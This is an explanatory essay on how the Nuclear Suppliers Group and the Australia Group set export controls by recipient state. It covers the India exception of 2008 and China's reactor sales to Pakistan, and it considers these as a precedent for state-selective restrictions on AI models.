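# Export Controls by Recipient State in the Australia Group and Nuclear Suppliers Group, as a Precedent for AI

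## What the two supplier groups are and what they control

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Australia Group (AG) are informal groups of governments that coordinate their export controls, the rules that require a company or laboratory to get a state licence before sending certain goods or know-how abroad. The NSG covers items useful for nuclear weapons, and the AG covers items useful for chemical and biological weapons. Many of these items are dual-use, meaning that the equipment, material, software or technology has both civilian and weapons uses. Members do not want to stop trade in these items, but they want exporters to examine closely the buyer and the recipient state, the country to which the item would go. Governments and companies that supply artificial intelligence now face a similar problem, which the NSG has worked on for nuclear items for about fifty years and the AG for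 chemical and biological items for about forty.

### Origins

The nuclear controls begin with Article III.2 of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply. Non-nuclear-weapon states are all states except the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Safeguards are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts civilian material to weapons.

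The treaty left the phrase "especially designed or prepared" undefined. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger to agree on what it meant and to set common conditions of sale, so that suppliers would compete on fair terms. The resulting list is called the "trigger list" because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards (Zangger Committee, 2000).

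India's 1974 test of a nuclear device showed that a state could divert technology supplied for peaceful purposes to other uses. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which reproduces the NSG's own history and does not name India at this point, lists the seven governments that then met in London: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. They first met in November 1975, according to NTI's reference page *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, and the nickname "London Club" dates from that meeting. The talks included suppliers that had not joined the NPT, such as France at the time, which could otherwise have exported without following the common rules.

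The London group published its guidelines in 1978 and then did very little until 1991. In 1990 a conference reviewing the NPT produced recommendations for closer coordination among suppliers. Soon afterwards Iraq, a party to the treaty, was found to have been buying dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and using them to build equipment that the guidelines did cover. These two events revived the group, and at Warsaw in 1992 its members adopted a second set of guidelines, for dual-use items. They also made new nuclear supply to non-nuclear-weapon states conditional on full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a state's nuclear material and not only what it imports.

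Iraq also prompted the creation of the Australia Group. In 1984 a UN mission found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, in violation of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, and there was clear evidence that it had obtained many of the materials through legitimate trade. That April, several countries began requiring export licences for certain chemicals. Their rules differed, and buyers tried to exploit the differences to get round the controls, according to *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005) by Romania's National Agency for Export Controls. Australia proposed that these countries harmonise their measures, and fifteen of them met in Brussels in June 1985.

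The Australia Group expanded its scope in response to new discoveries. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) recounts that controls became much stricter after a network of western firms was exposed in the late 1980s for having helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. The group added biological weapons to its remit at the start of the 1990s, and later added terrorists and other non-state actors.

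### Informal groups and national licences

Neither group rests on a treaty of its own. The AG's guidelines are a template that opens with "The Government of xxx". Each state fills in its name, and the text then reads as that government's own declaration of how it will behave. AG members take on no legally binding obligations towards one another. The NSG's guidelines are also voluntary. Members apply them through their own legislation and licensing, according to *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), delivered to the latest NPT review conference on the NSG chair's behalf.

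National law therefore makes the controls binding. An exporter in Germany or South Korea who ships a listed item without a licence breaks that country's law, and neither group plays any part in the prosecution or the licensing decision. According to the IAEA document, the NSG takes no collective decisions on licence applications and has no mechanism for limiting supply. The AG's guidelines leave each transfer to the "sole and sovereign judgment" of the exporting government.

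Both groups decide by consensus, so a single member can block a new entry on a control list or the admission of a new state. The NSG has no formal secretariat or general budget. Its chair rotates, Japan's mission in Vienna handles documents and meetings, the United States runs the information-sharing system, and Germany hosts the website. Australia permanently chairs the AG and houses its small secretariat in the Australian foreign ministry. Brockmann argues that this streamlines the work but leaves the group heavily dependent on one state.

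Both groups are informal, so a government that ignores the guidelines and sells something its partners would have refused breaks no treaty, and the other members are left with persuasion and diplomatic pressure. The advantage of informality is that the groups can amend their lists without waiting for dozens of parliaments to ratify a new text. The NSG agreed on 54 amendments in a single review that ended in 2013.

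### What the lists cover

The NSG keeps two lists, one for each set of guidelines. Its Trigger List, which overlaps closely with the Zangger Committee's, covers things made specifically for nuclear work:

- nuclear material, and the non-nuclear materials that reactors need;
- reactors and their equipment;
- plants and equipment for enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel, converting nuclear material, making fuel and producing heavy water;
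- the technology and software that go with any of these.

The Dual-Use List covers industrial items that could make a major contribution to a nuclear explosive or to a fuel cycle outside safeguards. The members keep its entries narrow and technically detailed. Much of this goes beyond what the NPT requires because, as Tropepi pointed out, Article III.2 covers neither dual-use equipment nor technology such as reactor designs.

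The AG has five lists. One covers precursors, which are chemicals that could be made into chemical weapons. Another covers chemical manufacturing equipment and its related technology and software, and a third covers biological equipment and its related technology and software. The fourth covers human and animal pathogens and toxins, and the fifth covers plant pathogens. Almost everything on these lists has a large civilian market, in pharmaceuticals, agriculture or ordinary chemical production, so the AG has always had to consider what a buyer intends to do with an item.

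Both groups also have their members apply catch-all controls, which cover unlisted goods when an exporter or a government has reason to suspect they are meant for weapons.

### Members and adherents

The NSG has 48 participating governments, including the United States, Russia and China. The AG had 42 countries and the European Union as members at its June 2026 plenary, according to the chair's statement (Australia Group, 2026). Russia and China are not in the AG, so its members are more like-minded than the NSG's. However, the NSG includes more of the major suppliers in its field, including some that distrust one another.

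Both groups have almost stopped adding members. The NSG's membership table shows no new member since Serbia joined in April 2013. The AG's newest member is India, which joined in 2018 (Australia Group 2025).

When a state applies to join the NSG, members consider whether it can supply listed items or has them passing through its territory, whether it has working export controls in law, and whether it belongs to and complies with the NPT, a regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty or an equivalent agreement. These are "factors" that members should consider, so they can still disagree about a state that meets most of them. The AG's written criteria are stricter. Applicants must be in good standing under both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties, make, export or tranship controlled items, and be willing to punish violations. The Australia Group's *Membership* rules out exceptions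 to any of these criteria. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*, every existing member must also agree to admit the applicant, and each considers whether it would be prepared to share intelligence with it.

A state outside a group can still become an adherent by pledging to follow the group's guidelines, and the pledge doesn't need anyone's approval. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* describes AG adherence as a unilateral political commitment that a state makes by notifying the chair. Kazakhstan did so in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro followed in 2025.

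The NSG counts six adherents: Israel, India, Pakistan, Namibia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. Adherence gives a state no rights or privileges in the group, but it does count in the state's favour if it later applies to join. Neither the NSG nor its members check whether adherents keep their commitments. Israel, India and Pakistan follow the NSG's rules when they export, but they never joined the NPT and so don't meet the group's main safeguards condition for buyers.

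### Treaty duties to withhold and to share

The groups present their guidelines as a way of carrying out the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993. Each treaty contains a duty to withhold help, which the NPT sets out in Article III.2. Article III of the BWC requires parties to prevent transfers that might help anyone acquire biological weapons, and Article I of the CWC forbids its parties to help anyone do what the convention prohibits.

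All three treaties also commit parties to share technology for peaceful purposes. These peaceful-uses clauses are Article IV of the NPT, Article X of the BWC and Article XI of the CWC. Article IV affirms an inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for it. The other two make similar commitments for biology and chemistry, and add that parties should not hamper one another's economic and technological development. No treaty defines the boundary between the duty to withhold and the commitment to share. The suppliers have set it themselves, in groups that most recipient states do not belong to, and many developing countries have long objected to this as discrimination.

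The treaties also differ in whom they restrain. The BWC and the CWC prohibit biological and chemical weapons for every party. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires safeguards only on exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, so nuclear export controls start from a legal division between states.

Since 2004, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 has obliged all states, whether or not they belong to a supplier group, to set up and enforce domestic controls, including export controls, against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. The resolution does not impose either group's lists, but a government writing its first control list will usually look for an existing one, and the NSG offers its guidelines for this purpose. Brockmann calls the AG's guidelines and lists de facto international standards. The lists thus apply through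 national law to exporters in states that had no say in drafting them.

### No list of banned countries

The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) name no banned country. They cover transfers of listed items to "any destination" beyond the exporting government's jurisdiction, including close allies and fellow members.

The Australia Group (AG) leaves its members to sort recipient states. Its guidelines give licensing officials criteria to weigh, such as the recipient state's chemical and biological capabilities and aims, the quality of its export controls, and the buyer's record. Governments may speed up licences for destinations with consistently excellent non-proliferation credentials, and each government judges for itself which destinations qualify. National law can also put countries into named groups. A destination-based control,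 meaning a rule whose strictness depends on the recipient state, can therefore rest on criteria or on a list of named countries, and AG members use both.

In practice the burden falls unevenly, as the Australia Group acknowledges. Its 2005 anniversary booklet says the licensing measures affect sales only to a small number of countries that show signs of wanting chemical or biological weapons. The group does name countries in its political statements. After the 2026 plenary, the chair reported that members had discussed proliferation activities in and by several countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

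The NSG also rarely names states, although its safeguards condition distinguishes between them more openly. VOA's *일본, 핵공급국그룹 총회서 북한 핵·미사일 문제 제기*, a Korean-language news report, noted that the declaration from the group's 35th plenary, in Buenos Aires, mentioned no particular state, even though Japan had raised North Korea's weapons at the meeting. The outright ban on supplying North Korea with NSG-listed items comes from Security Council resolutions.

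### Weapons uplift and three forms of AI restriction

These groups have given AI little attention so far. At the Australia Group's 2026 plenary, members discussed AI among other emerging technologies and noted its benefits and risks, but the chair's statement mentions no control on AI models.

The concern that connects AI to export controls is weapons uplift, meaning how much an AI system adds to someone's ability to make a weapon. Uplift depends on the recipient as well as the model, much as the danger of an exported fermenter depends on who has bought it. A model that explains well-known chemistry may help an untrained person a good deal but add nothing to what a state laboratory with experienced staff can already do. A model that solves hard engineering problems might help the laboratory but not the untrained person.

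A state-selective AI restriction denies AI access or weapons-relevant help to some states, or people linked to them, but not to others. These restrictions come in three forms, which work at different points and raise different objections.

One form of AI control restricts who may use a model. A company might refuse accounts to customers in certain countries, or a government might require a developer to get a licence before sending a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) abroad. This form is the closest to a destination-based export control. It is also the least selective, because it shuts out an excluded country's hospitals along with its weapons laboratories.

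A developer could let people in many countries use a model for translation or programming, but allow weapons-related help for some governments, perhaps its own and its allies', and block it for others. The developer would then have to know whom a user is really working for, which is the same end-user problem that export controls face. How far the law permits such favouritism also depends on the weapon. The NPT allows five states to have nuclear weapons, whereas the BWC and the CWC allow no party an offensive programme, so only protective and other peaceful work could lawfully be assisted.

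Developers may test a model before release and, if the uplift it gives passes a certain threshold, add safeguards or hold it back. Somebody has to decide whose programmes count towards that threshold. A threshold that considers only lone individuals and small groups will miss help to a state programme, and one that considers only hostile states will miss help to a friendly one. The developer can distinguish between states in this way without turning any customer away. It does so in the design of the test, which the states concerned may never see, and a model that passes can be sold to all of them.

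## How the Nuclear Suppliers Group sorts recipient states, and the exception for India

Part 1 of the NSG's guidelines, which covers the Trigger List, sets conditions that a state must meet before members sell to it. Part 2, which covers dual-use items, lists factors for officials to weigh. In 2008 the group exempted India from the most important condition in Part 1, and governments and analysts still disagree about how the exemption affected that condition.

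### Conditions for Trigger List items

A licensing officer might receive an application to export a primary coolant pump, which drives coolant through a reactor's core. A pump specially designed for this purpose is on the Trigger List, so Part 1 applies. The officer first checks the recipient's status under the NPT, which defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. India first tested in 1974, so it is a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty despite its arsenal, as the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* explained. The same applies to Pakistan and North Korea, which tested later.

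The main conditions in Part 1 are meant to keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and they apply only to sales to non-nuclear-weapon states. In the 2016 text, published in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), only the rules on re-export apply to every buyer. So a nuclear-weapon state can buy the pump without opening all its other nuclear plants to inspectors, but it must promise that any later recipient will accept the original supplier's terms.

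For any other buyer, the officer checks whether full-scope safeguards are in force. The buyer's agreement with the IAEA must cover its present and future peaceful activities. The older Zangger Committee asks for less. Its 2026 working paper, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), requires a buyer outside the treaty to accept safeguards on the supplied equipment and the material that passes through it. Under that rule, a state could import an inspected power reactor and keep a nearby weapons plant closed to inspectors.

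NSG members closed this gap with their 1992 condition, which a committee of the 1990 NPT review conference had recommended. In 1995 the treaty's parties endorsed the policy, agreeing that new supply arrangements should require full-scope safeguards and a legally binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. The NPT already obliges its non-nuclear members to accept such safeguards, so the condition adds no safeguards obligation for most of them. It mainly excludes India, Pakistan and Israel from nuclear supply.

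Part 1 allows two exceptions to its requirement for full-scope safeguards. In exceptional cases, a member may make a sale it considers essential to the safe operation of an existing plant, provided that the plant is under safeguards. The requirement also does not apply to agreements and contracts drawn up on or before 3 April 1992. For a supplier that adopted the guidelines later, it applies only to agreements drawn up after the supplier's date of adherence. China has relied on this exemption for older agreements, known as grandfathering, to build reactors in Pakistan.

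The officer also needs formal assurances from the recipient's government, not just a promise from the company buying the pump. The government must exclude any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device and agree on how it will protect the item from theft. It must also promise to replace the existing safeguards agreement if it ends. If the IAEA becomes unable to inspect, the two governments have to work out another form of verification, and a recipient that rejects it should let the supplier take the items back. NSG members give the same assurances when they import, which affects most of them because few have a self-sufficient nuclear industry.

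A supplier can still refuse a state that passes all of these tests. The group adopted its Non-Proliferation Principle in 1994, after Iraq's case had shown that treaty membership alone was not sufficient assurance. Under the principle, members should authorise a Trigger List export only if satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The group later extended the principle to cover nuclear terrorism. The principle lists no criteria for this judgement. A government may rely on intelligence that it cannot share with the buyer, and the buyer cannot appeal to the group.

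The NSG says in its own history (IAEA document, May 2026) that its members have turned down few NPT parties and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. The document gives no figures, so an outsider cannot check the claim.

In 2005 the group added rules for recipients that break their safeguards agreements. While the IAEA investigates a serious breach, suppliers should consider suspending Trigger List exports. If the agency's 35-member Board of Governors finds non-compliance, or decides that it cannot verify that no material has been diverted, members support suspension and hold an extraordinary plenary within a month. Each government still decides for itself whether to suspend exports, unless the UN Security Council decides for them. The 2005 plenary also made the recipient's own export controls a criterion of supply, because goods may be re-exported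 from a state that cannot police its border.

### Enrichment and reprocessing technology

Enrichment raises the proportion of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent fuel. Both serve civilian nuclear power, but both can also produce the explosive material for a bomb. Obtaining that material is the hardest part of building a bomb, and a country that imports a working enrichment plant, unlike one that imports only a coolant pump, can produce it. The country could later leave the NPT and keep the plant.

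For decades the NSG asked its members only to exercise restraint in selling these technologies. In 2004 US President George W. Bush proposed that members refuse to sell them to any state that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. His proposal would have permanently divided NPT parties into owners and customers, and many of them objected. Members eventually agreed to set criteria that any NPT party could in principle meet. The agreement took almost a decade to negotiate, according to *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (Viski 2012).

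Suppliers disagreed over what kind of criteria to use. Objective criteria concern facts that anyone can check, such as whether a treaty is in force. Earlier drafts included subjective criteria, which would have required suppliers to judge whether a country had a convincing reason to want enrichment, or whether a sale might destabilise its region. A state could meet every objective requirement, fail one of these judgements, and have no way to remedy the failure. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) describes the final version as a patchwork compromise between states most anxious to stop the technology spreading and states that also feared discrimination by the few countries that dominate commercial fuel processing.

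Members adopted the new rules at Noordwijk in the Netherlands in June 2011. Paragraph 6 of Part 1 now bars the transfer of enrichment or reprocessing plants, equipment and technology unless the recipient meets at least these six criteria:

- It is a party to the NPT and fully complies with it.
- It has no unresolved serious safeguards breach before the IAEA Board, is under no Board demand for further steps to restore confidence, and is not a state where the agency has reported that it cannot carry out safeguards.
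- It follows the NSG guidelines and has reported to the Security Council that it has effective export controls.
- It has an agreement with the supplier's government on non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and re-export.
- It has promised the supplier to meet agreed standards of physical protection.
- It has committed itself to IAEA safety standards and adheres to accepted international safety conventions.

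The subjective criteria remain in a much weaker form. Suppliers must consult the recipient to make sure the technology is for peaceful purposes, and may consider "any relevant factors" at their national discretion. The group therefore has no common test of a country's motives, but each member can apply its own. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011) emphasised the agreed criteria and welcomed a rule that limited transfers to states that comply with their obligations.

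Paragraph 6 also requires an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared activities. This was awkward for Argentina and Brazil, which belong to the NSG and have enrichment programmes but had not accepted a protocol. They inspect each other through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich examined how ABACC bears on the protocol requirement in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*. The final text accepts, "pending" a protocol, safeguards arrangements that the IAEA Board has approved and that include a regional system for accounting for nuclear material, and it sets no deadline for the protocol.

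The clause does not name Argentina or Brazil, but it fits their situation closely. Both had to agree to any change in the guidelines, so a version that excluded them could not have passed. A state with a similar objection but no seat in the NSG would have been much less likely to get such a clause.

Even when a country meets the criteria, suppliers should avoid transferring design and manufacturing knowledge for enrichment technology that was proven on a significant scale by the end of 2008. They should deliver the plant as a "black box" that the buyer cannot copy. They should also seek a legally binding promise that the plant will not enrich uranium above 20 per cent. Members allowed partners in joint enrichment companies to share the knowledge among themselves.

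### Factors for dual-use items

Part 2 covers machine tools, measuring instruments and other industrial goods that mostly go to factories with no connection to nuclear work. A ban on sales to every state without full-scope safeguards would stop a lot of ordinary trade. Under the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), the officer instead considers the risk of diversion.

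The basic rule forbids transfers to a non-nuclear-weapon state for use in a nuclear explosive or in fuel-cycle work outside safeguards. It also forbids any transfer with an unacceptable risk of diversion to such work or to nuclear terrorism. The guidelines list nine factors for assessing that risk. Some concern the state's treaties and safeguards, any facilities it keeps outside inspection, its policies on proliferation, and whether its export controls could prevent a resale. Others concern the buyer and the sale, including past illegal purchases, earlier refusals to supply the buyer, and whether the item suits the stated use. For example, a small textile company that orders equipment precise enough to make centrifuge parts should attract attention in any country.

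None of the nine factors decides the case alone. Full-scope safeguards, an absolute requirement in Part 1, are only one consideration in Part 2. An exporter could therefore send a controlled machine tool to a car factory in a country outside the NPT, if the buyer states where and how it will use the tool and promises not to use it for nuclear explosives or unsafeguarded fuel-cycle work. This flexibility spares ordinary industry, but it makes decisions harder to predict, because two governments can both follow the guidelines, weigh the same factors and reach opposite decisions.

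### The same request from different states

The guidelines give different answers for the coolant pump and for the technology of the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium.

| Recipient state | Reactor coolant pump | Gas centrifuge technology |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-weapon state under the NPT | No full-scope safeguards needed; conditions on re-export apply | The six criteria do not apply; re-export needs the supplier's consent |
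| NPT party with full-scope safeguards and a clean record | Permitted once its government gives the assurances and the supplier is satisfied about the risk | Possible if it meets paragraph 6, but normally without the design and manufacturing knowledge |
| NPT party that the IAEA Board has found in breach | Members support suspension; each government decides | Barred until the breach is resolved and the state meets the other criteria |
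| State outside the NPT without full-scope safeguards | Refused, apart from the safety and grandfathering openings | Refused |
| India | Permitted for a safeguarded civilian plant | Refused under the 2011 criteria |

An NPT party with a good record can buy the pump fairly easily, but it cannot expect to buy centrifuge technology as easily. The guidelines distinguish more between these two items than between many of the states that might request them.

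Oddly, a state that never joined the NPT fails the test for the pump at once, even if it has broken no safeguards promise. A party that has just broken its safeguards agreement still has one in force, so each supplier must make a fresh decision to suspend sales. In practice, the Non-Proliferation Principle should lead any cautious government to refuse that party too, but this depends on the government's judgement.

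### How India obtained its exception

India broke commitments to Canada and the United States to use their nuclear trade only for peaceful purposes when it set off a nuclear explosion in 1974. Several suppliers cut back their exports, and the 1992 condition then closed most of the remaining market to India. In July 2005 Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to restore civil nuclear cooperation. Singh risked his governing coalition over the plan. It needed a change in American law and, because the NSG works by consensus, the consent of all 45 governments then in the group.

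India offered commitments that the group recorded in its decision of 6 September 2008, published as the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)*. It would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones in phases, place the civilian ones under a new safeguards agreement and sign an Additional Protocol for them. It would also bring its export controls and lists into line with the NSG's, follow the group's guidelines, and keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that did not have it. Finally, India would continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty ending the production of material for nuclear weapons.

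In return, the NSG set aside the full-scope safeguards condition for India alone. Members could sell it Trigger List items for peaceful purposes in civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards. The group also waived the two dual-use factors that counted against India because it was outside the NPT, but only for sales to safeguarded civilian nuclear plants. Members agreed to tell each other at every plenary which Trigger List sales to India they had approved. The decision did not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state, and it left sensitive exports subject to paragraphs 6 and 7 of the guidelines.

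More than a dozen states, including China and Japan, at first tried to block even this exemption, according to the Southeast Missourian's *US-India nuclear agreement approved by 45-nation group*. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the demand for two changes to the American draft. One would have ended nuclear trade if India conducted another nuclear test, and the other would have prohibited certain transfers, such as enrichment and reprocessing technology. India insisted on what it called a "clean" exemption.

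The Vienna meeting ran to a third day. Varadarajan (2008) described small committees drafting compromise wording, which American diplomats took to the Indian side to approve, amend or reject. India thus had influence over the text that few countries outside a supplier group ever have. India accepted a final draft shortly before 11:30 on the Friday night, while a handful of members were still objecting.

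India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, had tried to meet their concerns that same day in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008). He presented India as a long-standing supporter of universal and non-discriminatory nuclear disarmament, repeated its commitment to a "voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing" (quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy), and said that India did not subscribe to any arms race. VOA reported that Austria cited these pledges as its reason for consenting. Ireland and New Zealand, the other remaining holdouts, also gave way.

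China's role is less clear. The arms control scholar Lewis (2008) wrote that Beijing had apparently tried privately to block the exception, and that Bush had apparently intervened with President Hu Jintao to overcome its opposition. China's public statement was mild and called for a balance between non-proliferation and wider access to civilian nuclear energy. Other members were more open about their unhappiness. One diplomat told Reuters that the decision had met with "complete silence", and that many felt the Americans had pressured them into it.

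The agreed text leaves the consequences of an Indian nuclear test unclear. New Zealand declared that it expected the exception to become void, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. The decision itself has no automatic cut-off and only requires members to meet if one of them thinks circumstances call for it. Because the group decides by consensus, a single government could then block a joint decision to stop trade. Individual suppliers could still halt their own sales, as American law requires after a test unless the president intervenes.

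The US Congress approved the bilateral agreement within weeks, by 298 votes to 117 in the House of Representatives and 86 to 13 in the Senate. To speed up the House vote, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice promised to seek an NSG ban on enrichment and reprocessing exports to states outside the NPT. The NSG imposed that ban through its 2011 criteria. The 2008 exception had left these exports under paragraph 6, so members excluded India by making NPT membership a requirement of that paragraph, without amending the exception.

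World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach* recorded that Indian politicians and newspapers called this a reversal. Nuclear Monitor's *New NSG guidelines limit India's access to sensitive nuclear technology* (2011) described it as a partial reversal, though it noted that some analysts were unsure about the wording. India had a reasonable political complaint, since it had sought full civil nuclear cooperation, but its case on the text was weaker. Members had been discussing the NPT criterion before the 2008 vote, and the expectation that they would adopt it helped Washington persuade doubtful governments to accept the exception without a specific ban.

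### Why India's membership bid stalled

The exception allowed India to buy nuclear goods but gave it no vote in the NSG. The United States announced its support for Indian membership in 2010, and India and Pakistan both applied in May 2016. At the Seoul plenary that June, members could not agree to admit either country but decided to keep discussing the participation of states outside the NPT.

One factor in admission to the group is whether a state belongs to the NPT or an equivalent treaty, and India does not. Its supporters argued that the factors are not binding, and that India already controlled its exports as the group required. China, the most prominent opponent, wanted members to agree on a non-discriminatory approach to all states outside the NPT before considering individual applicants. Several other governments also preferred general criteria to another decision for India alone.

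China's position has a principled basis, because the NSG exists largely to support a treaty that India rejects. It also serves China's rivalry with India and its friendship with Pakistan. The principle and these interests both give China a reason to oppose India's application, so its opposition doesn't show which matters more. India's admission to the Australia Group doesn't show this either, because China has no vote there and India belongs to the chemical and biological weapons treaties that count for entry.

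In late 2016 Rafael Grossi, who had chaired the NSG before the Seoul meeting, circulated a draft list of commitments for applicants outside the NPT. It included an understanding that one such state, once admitted, would not block another. The NSG decides by consensus, so India as a member could otherwise keep Pakistan out permanently. India could also veto the group's response to any further Indian nuclear test. The draft did not produce an agreement.

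Ten years after applying, India is still not a member, and the IAEA document of May 2026 still lists treaty adherence as a factor in admission. India is probably less eager to join than it would have been without the exception, since it can already import reactors and fuel. Membership would mainly give it status and a say in future rules.

### China's reactors in Pakistan

Pakistan has nuclear weapons, no full-scope safeguards and no exception of its own, so a new reactor sale by an NSG member should fail the safeguards test. China has nevertheless continued to build reactors there. When it joined the NSG in 2004, it had already built one power reactor at Chashma in Punjab and contracted for a second, and members accepted that it could complete this work.

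China later agreed to supply Pakistan with a third and fourth reactor at Chashma, which became public around 2010, and then two larger ones near Karachi. China argued that the reactors were covered by a cooperation agreement the two countries had made before China joined the NSG. American officials disputed this. They said that when China joined, it had told the group about the second Chashma reactor and continuing support for existing plants, but had mentioned no further reactors.

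China and its critics disagree about which reactor sales an old agreement can exempt from the full-scope condition. For a country that adopted the guidelines after April 1992, the 2016 text applies the condition only to "agreements" drawn up after its adherence. China can argue that a framework for cooperation is an agreement and covers each later reactor, so a broad enough framework could exempt new sales indefinitely. The critics limit the exemption to specific projects, which better suits a clause meant to let suppliers honour existing promises. The same guidelines commit suppliers to apply the full-scope policy to grandfathered agreements as early as possible, and an open-ended series of reactors conflicts with that commitment.

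China and Pakistan have not published the terms of their agreement, so outsiders cannot fully test China's claim. The NSG has no tribunal to rule on it, and a consensus against China would need China's own consent. The reactors are under IAEA safeguards, so they would meet the Zangger Committee's weaker condition. The dispute is about the rest of Pakistan's nuclear programme, which remains closed to inspection.

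Construction of a fifth reactor at Chashma, in Pakistan, began at the end of 2024, more than twenty years after China joined the group. China supplies Pakistan under its own interpretation of the group's rules, which did not require any other member's consent. India's imports are allowed by a decision that every member, including China, accepted, with public conditions and regular reports.

### Whether the exception strengthened or damaged the rule

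Rice called the India decision a "very big step forward for the nonproliferation framework". The case for it is that India was not going to give up its weapons or join the NPT. Isolating India left its civilian plants largely outside inspection, whereas a bargain could bring more of them under safeguards and tie India to the group's export rules. Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, also saw the decision as recognition of what he called India's impeccable non-proliferation credentials. On this view, a state that already exports responsibly has earned different treatment from one that does not.

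India conceded less than its list of pledges suggests. It had already declared its testing moratorium. It chose which facilities to call civilian, and the Arms Control Association judged that the Additional Protocol would be largely symbolic because India would continue to run a weapons sector outside safeguards. Foreign uranium for civilian reactors could also free India's limited domestic supply for military use. Inspectors at the civilian plants could not prevent this, because no material would be diverted from those plants.

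The Arms Control Association, which opposed the exception, argued in the news report *India, U.S. Plan Push on Atomic Agreement in Congress* that it "erodes the credibility" of efforts to reserve nuclear trade for states that meet global standards. Countries that renounced nuclear weapons had accepted full-scope safeguards as one condition of access to that trade. India now had access to most of the same trade while keeping its weapons, which gave critics a new example to support their old complaint of a double standard. The decision was also hard to reconcile with the 1995 NPT commitment on new supply, which made no exception for states outside the treaty that had good nonproliferation records.

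Later NPT conferences have not cleared this up. The 2010 action plan referred to the 1995 decision in general terms, but only encouraged exporters to "consider" whether a recipient had brought its IAEA safeguards obligations into force. The committee chair's report at the 2022 conference expressly mentioned the full-scope condition, but the conference ended without an agreed outcome, according to the NPT Briefing Book.

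Some of the worst fears about the exception have not come true. India has not tested since 1998, no other country has received an exception, and the 2011 rules tightened access to enrichment technology for every state outside the NPT. Members were still reporting on their trade with India in 2026, as the 2008 decision required. China's cooperation with Pakistan began long before 2008, so its sales there are weaker evidence of damage than they first appear. But the exception did make those sales harder to oppose, because Washington could hardly present full-scope safeguards as an absolute condition after spending three years persuading others to waive them for India.

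The more lasting problem was how the group wrote the exception. Members named India and listed India's own promises instead of setting conditions for any state in its position. This was quicker, and perhaps the only version that could have won consensus, since Pakistan was the next likely applicant. But it left the NSG without an agreed standard for the next case, so when India and Pakistan both applied for membership in 2016, members had to start debating one from scratch.

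## How the Australia Group and national laws sort recipient states

Licensing officers in Australia Group states judge each export application on its merits, and national law determines which exports need an application. The group's guidelines do not require a recipient state to pass any fixed test before a member may sell to it, such as the full-scope safeguards that NSG members require for Trigger List sales.

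### Factors for judging an application

A company might apply to export a fermenter, a sealed tank for growing micro-organisms or cells. Under the Australia Group guidelines, the company's government should refuse if it judges that the buyer intends the tank for a chemical or biological weapons programme or for terrorism. It should also refuse if there is a significant risk of diversion. The second ground is probably more useful, because a government rarely has proof of what a buyer intends.

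The guidelines list eight factors for this judgement and leave governments free to consider others. One is the "capabilities and objectives" of the recipient state's chemical and biological activities. Capabilities can count for or against a sale, since a country with a large vaccine industry has an ordinary reason to buy fermenters but also has trained staff who could misuse them. Objectives are harder to assess because a laboratory developing vaccines against a pathogen may buy much the same equipment as one turning the pathogen into a weapon. The officer has to rely largely on intelligence and the country's past behaviour.

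The officer also considers how well the recipient state and any country the goods pass through control their own exports. A buyer in a country with weak controls could resell the fermenter without anyone checking. The officer then looks at which treaties apply, including the BWC and the CWC. The guidelines give treaty membership no fixed weight, so they do not automatically bar a sale to a state outside the BWC or guarantee one to a party.

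Most of the other factors concern the particular deal and resemble the NSG's factors for dual-use items. The officer also checks whether the buyer has diverted earlier purchases and whether it can store the item securely. If a broker is involved, the officer may want an authenticated certificate that names the importer and the final user.

Here too, two members can weigh the same factors and disagree. The Australia Group (2025) said after its fortieth-anniversary plenary that members "determine proliferation risks for themselves".

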